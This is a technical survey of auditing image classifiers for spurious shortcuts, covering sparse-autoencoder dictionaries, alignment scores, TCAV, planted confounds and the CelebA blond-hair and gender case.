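Larger dictionaries tend to divide concepts more finely. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes a direction for punctuation that splits into separate directions for commas, periods and question marks, leaving none for punctuation in general. A concept can also split into associated ideas. In *Causal Differentiating Concepts*, Goyal, Daumé and colleagues give the example of "Einstein", which a dictionary might represent as a combination of "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

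In a related problem called feature absorption, the general direction remains but fails to activate on some examples of its concept. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) attributes this to training that rewards sparsity, which penalizes activating both a general and a specific direction. In a face dictionary, "woman" might be inactive for blonde women because "blonde woman" already covers them. The auditor would then find no contribution from "woman" in the photographs where a blond-hair classifier benefits from using gender.

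Concepts that vary continuously can be divided in further ways. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) found that language models represent concepts such as age, temperature and colour along curves or curved surfaces. A dictionary can cover such a shape with directions that each respond to a small part of the range. It can also use many redundant directions at once, which the paper terms dilution. In the paper's synthetic tests, the result depended strongly on how many directions each input could use, and about four worked best. Unrelated concepts shared directions when the limit was lower, and the directions became redundant when it was much higher.

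These two kinds of division affect an audit differently. Forty directions that are active together may all have low alignment scores. Forty directions that each cover a fortieth of the range may all have an alignment score of 1, but if each has a strength of 1 when active, its average contribution over the whole range is only 0.025. Ranking by alignment would therefore include the second group, but ranking by mean contribution might not.

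In both cases, the solution is to add up the contributions of related directions. For a group G,

Σ_{i∈G} z_i(w_i·θ) = θ·(Σ_{i∈G} z_i w_i).

The right side is the score for the part of the activation that the group rebuilds, so the total is the same however the dictionary divides that part, as long as the auditor includes every direction involved.

Finding the complete group is harder. Similar names can help identify some of its directions, but Bhalla and colleagues found that similarity between the directions was not enough. They instead fitted a statistical model of which directions were active together and which excluded one another. This recovered the correct groups in their synthetic data, but they warn that directions responding to several concepts make the method unreliable in real models.

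The auditor can also report how much of the gap between the average positive and negative logits the short list explains. If the top twenty directions account for only 40% of it, a confound could easily be among the thousands ranked below them.

### Confounds the dictionary leaves out

Some confounds have no direction in the dictionary. Training reduces the squared reconstruction error, and representing something small or rare reduces that error very little. Suppose a photographer's signature appears in 1% of the pictures and shifts their activations by 0.1. Representing it perfectly would reduce the squared error by 0.01 in those pictures, or 0.0001 on average. A classifier with a weight of 20 along the direction of that shift would still change its logit by 2 whenever the signature appeared.

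The dictionary may also use up its capacity on other concepts. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) shows that dividing one curved concept among more directions can slightly reduce the training loss, possibly leaving rarer concepts unlearned.

Variance can be a poor predictor of importance. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* reviews an experiment in which researchers split vectors for concepts in a language model into two parts, one of which typically held only 6–7% of the variance. When they replaced this small part with the corresponding part for a second concept, the second concept appeared among the model's five most likely outputs in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they replaced the much larger part instead.

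Dictionaries for large language models leave out a substantial part of the activations. The same survey reports that three dictionaries for Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet each explained at least 65% of the variance, so they may have missed as much as 35%. For Gemma 2 9B, a curve fitted to dictionaries of increasing size levels off with about 19% of the variance still unexplained, although this extrapolates beyond the sizes tested.

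The residual contains structure as well as random noise. In open dictionaries, a linear function of the activation could predict the residual with an average R² (the share of variance explained in each entry) of 0.15 to 0.72. Some of this is harmless, because a penalty on the z values makes them too small and so leaves part of a concept that the dictionary does contain in the residual. But a linear classifier works from the same activation, so it can use any confound left in the residual.

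The auditor can look for a concept missing from the dictionary by treating θ·r as the contribution of an unnamed concept. If its average differs between the classes, the auditor can examine the inputs with the highest and lowest values to see what they have in common. This won't catch every missing concept, because the encoder may use other directions to approximate one. If there is no direction for "woman", part of gender's effect may appear under "long hair".

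### Different dictionaries for the same activations

The list of suspect concepts can also depend on the random numbers used to start training. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of sparse autoencoders that differed only in those numbers. They counted a direction as shared if both its encoder and decoder vectors had a close match in the other autoencoder. The pairs shared 42% of about 32,000 directions on the small language model Pythia 160M, and 30% of 131,000 on Llama 3 8B. When they trained nine autoencoders on Pythia, about 35% of the directions in each had no match in any of the others. Many unmatched directions had clear meanings, so a single run probably misses some concepts that a person could name.

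Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report more encouraging results in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 dictionaries of about 16,000 directions each on GPT-2, an older language model, and found that a direction reappeared in another dictionary about 75% of the time on average. Most directions appeared in nearly every dictionary or in almost none. The smaller dictionaries may explain part of the difference, since Paulo and Belrose found that agreement fell as dictionaries grew.

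The unstable directions also mattered less to GPT-2's predictions. Removing large numbers of them had only a modest effect, while removing far fewer stable ones did more damage. That is reassuring about the language model as a whole, but less so about a particular classifier, because the unstable directions mostly responded to surface features such as word fragments, capital letters and punctuation. A text classifier could easily use one of these as a shortcut.

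Even with a fixed dictionary, the contributions may not be unique, as the earlier "blonde woman" example showed. Nelson and colleagues prove that this ambiguity can affect a whole dataset. They construct a dictionary for which every continuous encoder has an equally accurate alternative that activates different directions on some inputs. Switching encoders changes the contributions but not the alignment scores.

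The paper also gives conditions under which the values are nearly unique. The main one is that directions must be close to perpendicular, whether they are active on the same input or on different ones, so that combining them gives a vector Wz whose squared length is close to that of z. "Woman" (0, 1) and "blonde woman" (0.8, 0.6) fail this test because one unit of each gives the vector (0.8, 1.6), which has a squared length of 3.2, while the squared length of z is 2. An auditor can run the same calculation on suspect directions in a real dictionary before trusting how it divides the score among them.

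Repeating the audit with several dictionaries helps find concepts that a single dictionary misses. A direction with a 30% chance of appearing in any one dictionary has an 83% chance of appearing in at least one of five. If the chance for one dictionary is 5%, the chance for five is only 23%.

Comparing groups of unstable directions across dictionaries may be better than comparing individual ones. Gerasimov and colleagues found that these directions changed from run to run but together covered much the same part of the activation space. A group's total contribution can therefore be more reproducible than any of its members' scores, but it is also less specific. For a photograph of a blonde woman, the combined contribution of "blonde woman" and "woman" does not separate the effect of her hair on the score from the effect of her gender.

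## Demonstrations on a blond-hair classifier

Kaushik and colleagues give the most direct demonstration of the method on a face classifier, auditing a single blond-hair probe with two dictionaries. One dictionary produced concepts suggestive of gender, and the other produced mostly animals.

### One probe, two dictionaries

Kaushik and colleagues trained the probe, a linear classifier, by logistic regression on CLIP embeddings of CelebA's training photographs. The probe has no constant term, so its score is θ·x. The dictionaries came from a different dataset, Conceptual Captions, which has about three million captioned web images. Each dictionary has 8,192 directions, which they named using the 15,000 words and phrases described earlier.

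One of the dictionaries comes from an ordinary sparse autoencoder, so many of its directions are active only for pictures or only for text. In *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-Language Model Embedding Spaces*, Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025) also found that most concepts in the dictionaries they trained on CLIP and similar models were specific to either pictures or text, with links between matching picture and text concepts.

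The split arises because CLIP places pictures and captions in separate regions of its space, even though each picture is closer to its own caption than to other captions. An ordinary autoencoder rebuilds each embedding separately, so it can use one direction for a photograph of a blonde woman and another for the caption "blonde woman" with no penalty in the reconstruction error. A direction that describes only pictures may then be far from all 15,000 text entries used for naming, so the nearest entry may be a poor name for it.

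Kaushik and colleagues prove that the split is avoidable in principle. They start from a split dictionary that represents a set of picture–caption pairs exactly, and construct another in which each picture shares an active direction with its caption. This adds one direction for every pair, so with millions of pairs the dictionary would be far too large to use. The proof therefore does not show that an autoencoder of normal size can learn shared directions.

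They trained the second dictionary with the paired method introduced earlier, which favours directions that a picture and its caption share. Write z_i for the amount of direction i in a picture and u_i for the amount in its caption. Training adds a group-sparsity penalty to the two reconstruction errors:

λ Σ √(z_i² + u_i²), with λ = 0.05.

Suppose the picture and the caption each use one direction with a strength of 1. The sum is 2 if they use different directions and √2, or about 1.41, if they use the same one, so sharing lowers the sum. The method also hides about a fifth of the directions, chosen at random, from both the picture and the caption, to reduce the number that are never active.

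In a version trained on another captioned collection, MS COCO, the number of directions active for both pictures and captions rose from 5,364 to 6,909. This is a lenient count, since a direction qualifies if it is active for just one picture and one caption. A stricter test classified pictures by comparing their z values with those of the category names:

| Test | Ordinary dictionary | Paired dictionary | Original CLIP embeddings |
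|---|---:|---:|---:|
| CIFAR-10 (10 categories) | 66% | 84% | 92% |
| ImageNet (1,000 categories) | 30% | 37% | 69% |

Pairing recovered most of the lost accuracy for ten broad categories but little of it for a thousand specific ones, so names for specific concepts may still be unreliable with the paired dictionary.

### The two lists

Kaushik and colleagues list the names of the seven directions with the highest alignment scores in each dictionary:

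| Rank | Ordinary dictionary | Paired dictionary |
|---:|---|---|
| 1 | beautiful blonde | beautiful blonde |
| 2 | golden retriever | blond girl |
| 3 | cactus | golden retriever |
| 4 | polar bear | britney spears |
| 5 | bleach | blonde woman |
| 6 | heron | beautiful blonde |
| 7 | Australian shepherd | young blonde |

Six of the paired dictionary's names describe blond people, and all six suggest women. "Beautiful blonde" appears twice because two directions had the same nearest phrase. The ordinary dictionary's names include four animals and a cactus. The probe is the same in both cases, so the difference must come from the dictionaries or the names given to their directions.

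Kaushik and colleagues blame the naming step, which is plausible, but the lists alone cannot confirm it. The "cactus" direction might be active on photographs of blond people, in which case its name is wrong. If it responds to actual cacti instead, the name is right, but the direction contributes nothing to the score of any face. An alignment score does not distinguish these cases, but they could be told apart by looking at the pictures that activate the direction most and calculating its contributions on CelebA.

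The missing constant term could also contribute to the odd names. Only 15% of the training photographs show blond people, so the probe must give the average face a negative score. Without a constant, its weights have to point partly away from what the faces have in common, which might raise the scores of directions for things that look nothing like a portrait, such as herons. This can't be the whole explanation, because the same probe produced only one odd name with the paired dictionary. Refitting the probe with a constant would be an easy way to check.

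Preferring the paired list because it looks sensible is also risky. If a probe relied on something strange, an accurate list would look strange too.

### How strong the evidence for gender is

The paired list is weak evidence that this probe relies on gender. Kaushik and colleagues call it a suggestion and note that it agrees with what researchers already knew about a spurious correlation in CelebA. But a correlation in the data does not show that this probe learned the shortcut. The probe's worst-group accuracy would help show whether it did, but they do not report it. The low figures quoted earlier come from networks trained on CelebA, and a probe on CLIP embeddings could rely on gender more or less than those networks do.

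Knowing the expected answer also affects how people read the list. "Beautiful" appears twice and "young" once, so the names suggest attractiveness and age as well as gender. CelebA has labels for attractiveness and age, but the paper discusses only gender. A reader who had never heard of the gender confound might have suspected a different attribute.

The directions may be less specific to women than their names suggest. The names come from a vocabulary of words and phrases common in web captions. If it contains "blonde woman" but not "blond man", a direction for blond hair on anyone could be named "blonde woman". Even if that name is accurate, the direction doesn't show that the classifier uses gender, because it can score highly for a probe that ignores gender, as the earlier example showed. A direction named just "woman" would be better evidence, but the list has none.

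Seven directions also make up less than 0.1% of the dictionary, and the paper does not list the most negative scores, where a penalty for looking male would appear.

Finally, one probe is not enough to estimate the audit's error rate. Researchers would need to run the audit on many probes, some that rely on gender and some that do not, and count how often it classified each kind correctly.

### A gender-balanced probe as a control

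The most useful missing comparison is the same audit on a probe trained with equal numbers of blond men, blond women, non-blond men and non-blond women, so that gender does not predict hair colour in the training data. If this balanced probe gave "blonde woman" and "blond girl" the same scores as the original probe did, those scores would not be evidence of a gender shortcut.

CelebA has 1,387 blond men in its training set, so a balanced sample can contain at most 5,548 photographs. The original probe had about 163,000, and only 15% of them showed blond people. Comparing it directly with a balanced probe would therefore mix the effect of gender with those of sample size and the share of blond people. A fairer comparison is a new probe trained on a sample of the same size, also half blond, that keeps CelebA's original gender proportions within each hair colour:

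| Group | Balanced sample | Sample with original gender proportions |
|---|---:|---:|
| Blond women | 1,387 | 2,615 |
| Blond men | 1,387 | 159 |
| Non-blond women | 1,387 | 1,435 |
| Non-blond men | 1,387 | 1,339 |
| Total | 5,548 | 5,548 |

The auditor should compare the scores and not just the names, since "blonde woman" could easily stay near the top of the list after the shortcut had gone. After scaling both weight vectors to length 1, the auditor can subtract one set of scores from the other:

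w_i·θ_original − w_i·θ_balanced = w_i·(θ_original − θ_balanced).

Ranking directions by this difference removes much of what the probes share, including most of their reliance on hair colour. If the audit works, directions related to gender should move to the top or bottom of the ranking. Repeating the comparison with new random samples of the three larger groups would show how much of the difference is noise.

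Worst-group accuracy can confirm that balancing changed the probe's behaviour, as it did when Kirichenko and colleagues retrained the head of a CelebA network. If the original CLIP probe was already nearly as accurate on blond men as on everyone else, the audit would have little shortcut to find.

The control cannot isolate gender completely, because balancing gender also weakens the link between blond hair and makeup, which almost only women wear in CelebA. A large difference in scores would suggest that gender, or something correlated with it, is responsible.

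### Other correlates of blond hair

Hair volume, like gender, could mislead a blond-hair classifier. *Decompose-and-Compose* (Hosseini Noohdani, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) reports that hair volume also correlates with the blond label. The paper's method for reducing shortcuts combines parts cut from different images, which can separate a bird from its background but not hair colour from hair volume. The paper suggests that this limitation may explain the method's worst-group accuracy on CelebA, which was 81.9%, compared with 88.3% for a head retrained on balanced data. On the bird dataset, the two methods tied at 92.3%.

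CelebA also has labels for wavy hair and hats. Wavy hair could correlate with blondness if stylists often give blonde celebrities waves, and a hat could lower the chance of a blond label by covering the hair. Anyone with the labels can count how often these attributes occur together. Neither of Kaushik and colleagues' lists includes hair volume, waves or hats, but the probe may still use them. Hats would probably have a negative score, and hair volume might be spread over several directions.

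Inputs the classifier is unsure about can reveal correlates that are not apparent from the highest-scoring inputs. *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations* (O'Mahony, Nikolov and O'Sullivan, 2024) demonstrated this with a network that classified white shapes on a black background. In about 60% of the training images, the shape's position matched its category, with squares on the left. The six test images with the highest scores for "square" were all large squares, with no obvious pattern in their positions. Among six images with scores near zero, three were other shapes on the left, which showed that the network associated squares with that position.

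They then applied the idea to a CelebA hair classifier. They took images with scores near zero, removed those with doubtful labels and grouped the rest by their activations. One group had hair between brown and blond, another had problems such as poor lighting, and the third consisted of blond people with short hair, strong jaws or other features associated with men. A person still had to notice what the third group had in common. Retraining the head on a balanced selection from these images raised worst-group accuracy from 47.8% to 85.5%, without any gender labels. This is better evidence of a shortcut than a list of names, because it identifies the people the classifier handles poorly and shows that retraining the head improves accuracy for them.

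### Robust neurons and skin colour

An earlier audit of a similar classifier, *Spuriosity Rankings* (Wang, Moayeri and colleagues, 2022), pointed to a different confound. It used individual neurons as its dictionary. Each neuron corresponds to one entry of the activation, so its alignment score is its weight in the head. The audit used a network that had undergone adversarial training, or training on images altered to fool it. Heatmaps for neurons in such networks tend to highlight parts of an image that make sense to people.

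Wang and colleagues kept this network fixed and trained a new head to distinguish blond from brown hair in CelebA, with 95.3% accuracy. They ranked neurons by average contribution to each class, then examined the heatmaps and the images that activated the highest-ranked neurons most and least. Some neurons responded to faces instead of hair, and the people in their most and least activating images appeared to be of different races. Wang and colleagues concluded that a model might associate brown skin with brown hair and so misclassify blond people with brown skin.

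This is a useful lead because the usual CelebA test measures only gender. But it comes from looking at a few images, and neither this audit nor the one by Kaushik and colleagues included a test of whether the suspected attribute changed the classifier's decisions. The two audits also used different classification tasks, networks and dictionaries, so it is not a contradiction that they flagged different attributes.

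Wang and colleagues made much stronger checks on ImageNet. Human annotators examined 5,000 pairs of categories and neurons and judged 630 of them spurious. In a further study, people confirmed that the neuron's heatmaps highlighted the same thing across many images for 95.3% of the pairs. For each affected category, the researchers compared accuracy on the ten images that activated the spurious neurons most strongly with accuracy on the ten that activated them least. All 89 models were less accurate when the spurious attribute was weak or absent, generally by 10–30%.

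The auditor could use the same accuracy test for the suspected racial confound, ranking blond people by the face neuron's activation and comparing the classifier's accuracy at the top and bottom of the ranking. This does not require race labels, but someone would have to check that the ranking reflects skin colour and not, for example, lighting.

### Pathology slides with a reference answer

Lazard, Bouzid and colleagues (2026) tested their explanations more systematically in *Sparse concept attribution for histomorphological hypothesis generation from whole-slide classifiers*, an audit of networks that recognise types of cancer from scanned tissue slides. Each network divides a slide into small tiles, computes an embedding for each tile and takes a weighted average of the embeddings. A linear head then classifies the slide from this average.

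Their dictionary consists of the text embeddings of 989 terms for visible tissue features, so the directions have names from the start. To reduce the gap between image and text embeddings, they subtract the average image embedding from the first and the average text embedding from the second. They describe each slide with about 25 terms, calculate each term's contribution to the classifier's score and keep the residual. A language model turns the average contributions for a class into a short description.

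Lazard and colleagues compared these descriptions with pathologist-checked reference texts for 11 classes in seven classification tasks. Another language model judged the match by an F1 score, which combines the share of statements that are correct with the share of reference features that the description includes. The average score was 0.50, compared with 0.09 for descriptions generated from randomly chosen terms. A method that used the similarity between each tile and every term, without a sparse decomposition, scored 0.11, which was statistically indistinguishable from the random-term baseline. A pathologist also graded 47 descriptions, and these grades correlated strongly with the automatic ones (0.87).

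The face audit could easily copy the pathology study's random baseline by drawing seven random directions many times and counting how often their names suggest women. In the pathology study, the random score varied from 0.02 to 0.23 between classes, so a description can look partly right by luck.

The choice of embedding model affected the explanations more than the classifications. Classifiers built on three models all had an AUROC above 0.86, so they ranked a random positive slide above a random negative one more than 86% of the time. But the F1 scores of their explanations were 0.50, 0.27 and 0.22, which shows that an accurate classifier can come with a poor explanation. Some errors occurred because terms with different meanings had nearly identical embeddings. Nearest-word naming in CLIP could have the same problem.

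Lazard and colleagues also tried discarding the residual and classifying slides from the named terms alone. Average AUROC fell only from 0.95 to 0.93, but for one breast cancer task it fell from 0.92 to 0.86. Decisions at the default threshold could also change substantially until they recalibrated the classifier. They repeated the audit on slides from another collection for three of the tasks. The descriptions held up for lung cancer, but their F1 scores fell from 0.52 to 0.31 for breast cancer and from 0.43 to 0.27 for colon cancer. The new collections for those two cancers were small, which may explain part of the drop.

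These checks measure whether a description agrees with medical knowledge, not whether it reveals shortcuts. If a classifier relied on the staining style of one hospital, a description that identified this would score badly, while a textbook account of the tumour would score well. Lazard and colleagues also removed dictionary terms that did not describe tissue, so the method is unlikely to reveal such a shortcut. It would have to appear in the residual or under the name of a tissue feature that resembles it.

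## Concept activation vectors and planted confounds

Nobody knew for certain which shortcuts the blond-hair classifiers had learned, so researchers could not check the audits against a known answer. Researchers can create a known answer by planting a confound. They add an artificial mark to the training images of one class, confirm that the classifier relies on it, and check whether an audit finds it. The best-known test of this kind included an older method, testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV), in which the auditor chooses the concepts in advance.

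### How TCAV works

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced TCAV to measure how much a concept affects a network's score for a class. To find out whether stripes affect the score for "zebra", an auditor would take these steps:

1. **Collect examples.** Gather pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures. In one of Kim and colleagues' tests, 30 pictures per concept were enough.

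2. **Train a separator.** Run both sets through the network, record the activations at one layer and train a linear classifier to tell them apart.

3. **Take the normal.** The separator's weight vector is perpendicular to the boundary between the two sets. Scaled to length 1, it is the concept activation vector v.

4. **Compute the derivative.** For each zebra picture, calculate how fast the zebra score h rises as the activation x moves along v: S(x) = ∇h(x)·v.

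5. **Count the positive derivatives.** The TCAV score is the share of zebra pictures for which S(x) is above 0.

6. **Compare with chance.** Repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with new random pictures. A random direction should give a score of 0.5 on average, so a t-test checks whether the scores differ from 0.5.

Kim and colleagues applied this to two widely used image networks. The concept "female" was highly relevant to the class "apron", and a concept for one racial group was relevant to "ping-pong ball", although neither network had gender or race among its labels.

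A separator can be accurate and still give a poor concept direction. *Probing the Probes* (2025) shows that separators often reach high accuracy while relying heavily on features that only correlate with the concept. For example, if most of the striped pictures showed animals, v could partly represent animals.

### The special case of a linear classifier

At a middle layer of a network, the derivative generally varies from picture to picture. At the layer that feeds a linear head or probe, the score is h(x) = θ·x + b, so the gradient is θ for every input and

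S(x) = θ·v.

Every picture therefore gives the same derivative, so the share of positive derivatives is either 0 or 1. Aslam, Chattha and colleagues (2026) prove this in *E-TCAV* and use it to save computation, by calculating one inner product instead of a derivative for every picture.

The quantity θ·v is the alignment score from the dictionary audit, with the auditor's own direction v in place of a dictionary direction w_i. The TCAV score depends only on the sign of θ·v and ignores its size. Derivatives of 0.01 and 5 both give a TCAV score of 1, although the second concept has 500 times the effect on the logit. For a linear classifier, an auditor should therefore report θ·v itself.

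A TCAV score of 1 does not establish that a concept has a large effect on a classifier, or any effect. Aslam and colleagues trained three networks to recognise blond hair in CelebA and tested the concept "necktie", because more than 99% of the blond people in the dataset do not wear one. At the last layer before the head, the TCAV score for "not blond" was exactly 1 in all three networks and in every repetition. They take this as a sign that they found the right direction. But the score would also be 1 if neckties had a tiny effect, and it could be 1 for a classifier that ignores neckties. People with ties are less often blond than people without, so a direction from one group's average to the other's also contains some information about hair colour.

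The two-entry example from earlier has the same problem. The hair-only probe has a derivative of 0.44 along the difference between the women's and men's average activations, and the mixed probe's derivative is about 1.55. TCAV gives both probes a score of 1 for "woman", though only the mixed probe uses gender.

Repeating the procedure does not solve this, because the t-test checks whether the sign of the effect is consistent, not whether the effect is large. Each run on a linear classifier gives a score of 0 or 1, and over 500 runs an average of 0.56 differs significantly from 0.5.

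When θ·v is close to 0, its sign can change with the choice of random examples. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) shows that the variance of the derivative is inversely proportional to the number of random examples. But the TCAV score may stay as variable as before if the true derivative is 0 for some inputs. Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026), in *α-TCAV*, trace the instability to the sudden jump in the count when the derivative crosses 0, and replace the jump with a smooth function. One version of their score estimates the probability that the concept has a positive influence, but θ·v is still needed to measure the size of that influence.

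### Captions on cabs and cucumbers

Kim and colleagues also planted a confound by writing captions on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers. They trained four networks on versions of the data that differed in how often the captions were correct. They then measured each network's accuracy on pictures without captions to find out whether it relied on the image or the caption.

For cabs, the networks relied more on the picture than on the caption, however reliable the captions were, and the TCAV scores reflected this. For cucumbers, accuracy without captions rose as the captions in the training data became less reliable, and the TCAV score for the picture rose with it. Heatmaps, which highlight the pixels that most affect a network's output, were much less useful. Fifty people used them to judge whether the picture or the caption mattered more, and were right 52% of the time, compared with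 50% for guessing.

In this experiment, the researchers gave TCAV the two right candidate concepts, picture and caption. An auditor who had not thought of captions would not have tested them.

### A tag, a stripe and a blur

Adebayo, Muelly, Kim and colleagues (2022) examined that case in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*.

They trained classifiers to sort X-rays of children's hands into five stages of bone development, to grade arthritis in knee X-rays, and to recognise ten breeds of dog. They planted a hospital tag, vertical stripes or a blurred background in the training images of one class. In the hand X-rays, for example, the tag marked the pre-puberty class.

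To confirm that a classifier had learned the shortcut, they calculated a spurious score. They added the signal to images that lacked it and that the classifier had not assigned to the marked class, then measured what share the classifier now assigned to that class. They called a classifier "spurious" if the score was above 0.85 for one of the signals, and "normal" if it was below 0.1 for every signal and every class.

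For a linear probe with two classes, the spurious score can be calculated from the logits. If the tag raises every logit by 3, an image switches to the positive class when its original logit was between −3 and 0. If 90% of the images with negative logits fall in that range, the spurious score is 0.9. With these thresholds, the experiment compares near-total reliance with almost none. Partial reliance, such as that of a blond-hair classifier that partly uses gender, would probably be harder to detect.

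Adebayo and colleagues then measured three aspects of each explanation method:

| Measure | Comparison | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Known signal | A spurious classifier's explanation of marked images, against the correct explanation | Whether the method finds a signal that the auditor looks for |
| Cause for concern | Spurious and normal classifiers' explanations of unmarked images | Whether anything looks wrong to an auditor who does not know the signal |
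| False alarm | Spurious and normal classifiers' explanations of marked images | Whether the method blames a signal that the classifier ignores |

For TCAV on the hand X-rays, the ordinary concepts were six regions that a radiologist examines, including the wrist and several finger joints. A radiologist marked each region in 325 images, and the researchers trained 100 separators per concept. They then used a statistical test to decide whether two sets of concept scores had different distributions.

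TCAV detected the tag and the stripes but not the blur when tested on the planted signal itself. Its scores for the ordinary concepts alone did not differ significantly between spurious and normal classifiers for any of the three signals. TCAV did not falsely suggest that normal classifiers relied on the signals, whereas heatmaps often highlighted the tag even when the classifier ignored it.

The failure on unknown signals is easy to understand for a linear classifier. Suppose learning the shortcut adds c times the tag's direction t to the weights θ, making them θ + ct. The score for "wrist", whose direction is v, is then θ·v + c(t·v). If t and v are perpendicular, the added term is 0 and the wrist's score does not change, however large c is. Accurate scores for concepts other than the tag can therefore fail to reveal the shortcut. The experiment is weaker evidence for this than the algebra,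 since a test that finds no significant difference may have missed a small one.

### A study of 200 people

Adebayo and colleagues also tested whether explanations help people. They recruited 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, and asked them to rate how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers told one group about possible spurious signals and told the other group nothing. Participants saw heatmaps, TCAV scores, the training images with the most influence on a prediction, or only the predictions. The median ratings were:

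| Explanation | Normal classifier, not told | Normal classifier, told | Spurious classifier, not told | Spurious classifier, told |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Heatmaps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

The only group that rejected the spurious classifier had seen TCAV scores and knew about the possible signals. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that concept activation helps people find visible signals they already know to look for, but that none of the methods reliably helps people who do not know what to look for.

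The ratings allow a slightly more favourable reading of the uninformed group. With TCAV scores, its median rating was one point lower for the spurious classifier than for the normal one, whereas with predictions alone it rated both 4. The informed group had the same one-point gap with TCAV scores, but both its medians were lower. The concept scores may therefore have raised doubts in the uninformed group without giving people enough reason to reject the classifier. Medians on a five-point scale are too coarse to settle this, and an auditor could not work out what to fix from a vague doubt.

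### Information that people cannot see

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that explanations can contain information about an unknown shortcut even if people fail to notice it. They replaced the human judge with a second classifier. For each of three artifacts (a small square, a stripe and random noise), they trained 200 networks on simple pictures of shapes, 100 that relied on the artifact and 100 that did not. They trained the second classifier to tell the two kinds of network apart using explanations from 70 of each, then tested it on explanations from the remaining 60. The explainer divergence score is its accuracy on this test, where guessing would give 50%.

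| Dataset and artifact | Heatmaps | Influential training images | Concept extraction |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| dSprites, square | 79.9% | 88.7% | 71.5% |
| dSprites, stripe | 83.1% | 88.1% | 70.7% |
| dSprites, noise | 71.7% | 79.5% | 74.4% |
| 3dshapes, square | 100% | 67.5% | 59.5% |
| 3dshapes, stripe | 99.6% | 86.7% | 72.0% |
| 3dshapes, noise | 98.7% | 70.3% | 56.9% |

All the methods beat chance, but Concept Model Extraction, which predicts concept labels from a network's activations, came last in five of the six comparisons. Its accuracy was 56–65% even on unmarked images from classes that had never contained the artifact, so learning a shortcut seems to change how a network represents unrelated images too. These figures do not measure TCAV's performance.

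This is good evidence that the explanations contain information about the shortcut, but it does not give an auditor a way to find an unknown one. The second classifier learned from 140 networks whose status the researchers knew, and half relied on the artifact it had to detect. An auditor who could build such a training set would already know the confound. It would be more realistic to train the second classifier on networks that rely on squares or stripes, for instance, and check whether it recognises networks that rely on noise.

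### Later tests of concept scores

In *Hide and Seek*, Tokas, Nair and colleagues (2026) compared TCAV scores with the effect of hiding a concept. They trained three image networks on CelebA and on a collection of everyday scenes, blacked out the part of an image that showed a concept, such as a facial attribute, and measured the change in the predicted probability. The rank correlation between these changes and TCAV scores was only 0.19 to 0.32 on CelebA and 0.03 to 0.12 on the everyday scenes. One plausible reason is that TCAV counts whether a concept's effect on each image is positive, not how large it is, so concepts with large and small effects can get the same score.

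Tokas and colleagues' own method automatically finds the relevant part of an image and masks it. Its results agreed with the measured effects better than TCAV's did, but the comparison favours their method because those effects were also measured by masking.

Poor directions may explain some of TCAV's errors. Pahde and colleagues made synthetic pictures of birds in which a single part, such as the beak or the wings, defined each class and the other parts varied at random. A classifier had to use the defining part, so that part's TCAV score should have been far from 0.5. The scores were as far from 0.5 as possible in all three networks with pattern directions, but in only one with separator weights.

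A concept can also look important just because of the data the auditor uses. In *ICON decomposition*, Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) trained ten skin-cancer classifiers on images in which between 0% and 90% of the melanomas had an artificial microscope-lens mark. They then audited the classifier that had never seen the mark, using test images in which the mark's correlation with melanoma rose from 0.30 to 0.94. The audit wrongly identified the mark as important. A probe for it accounted for up to 12% of the total importance across 18 concepts and classes, and scores based on concept activation vectors also stayed high.

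Rane and colleagues' alternative divides the variance of a layer's activations among all the concepts at once and gives any shared part to the concept with the strongest link. It assigned less than 1% to the mark in the last two layers of the clean classifier. Across the ten classifiers, the mark's share of importance at the output rose from about 0% to 43% as the shortcut grew stronger.

These false alarms do not necessarily apply to θ·v, which depends on how the classifier weights a concept. Rane and colleagues criticise scores that measure whether a layer's activations contain the concept. But θ·v can still give a false alarm if most of the marked images show melanomas, because v, which is learned from those images, will then partly represent melanoma, and θ·v will be high for any good skin-cancer classifier.

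Their method still needs the auditor to list the concepts, but it reports how much of the variance the list leaves unexplained. For the output of a network that estimates age from brain scans, this was about 22%. A large unexplained share is a sign that something may be missing, much like a large θ·r in a dictionary audit, but it does not identify what is missing.

### Whether a dictionary removes the need for a suspect

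With an unsupervised dictionary, a direction for a hospital tag can appear in the ranking even if the auditor never thought to look for one. Alignment scores also require no inputs, so the direction could rank highly even if none of the auditor's X-rays had a tag. These are advantages in the situation where TCAV failed, when the signal was unknown and the auditor had only unmarked images to inspect.

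However, the dictionary must contain a direction for the confound. Adebayo and colleagues briefly examined an older form of automatic discovery, which cuts images into segments and uses groups of similar segments as concepts. The tag became its own segment in only 25% of the examples, and the approach did not work for the stripes or the blur. A sparse autoencoder does not cut up images, so it could in principle represent a blur, but one trained on ordinary web photographs may have no direction for a particular hospital's tag. The directions a dictionary learns also depend on the random starting point of training. Paulo and Belrose found that this dependence was stronger in dictionaries that keep a fixed number of directions active, like the CLIP dictionaries of Kaushik and colleagues, than in dictionaries trained with a sparsity penalty.

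If the direction exists and ranks highly, someone still has to recognise it as a problem. This is easier than guessing the confound in advance. Almost anyone would notice "hospital" near the top of the list for a bone-age classifier, but a blurred background might be listed as "portrait", which looks harmless for a dog-breed classifier.

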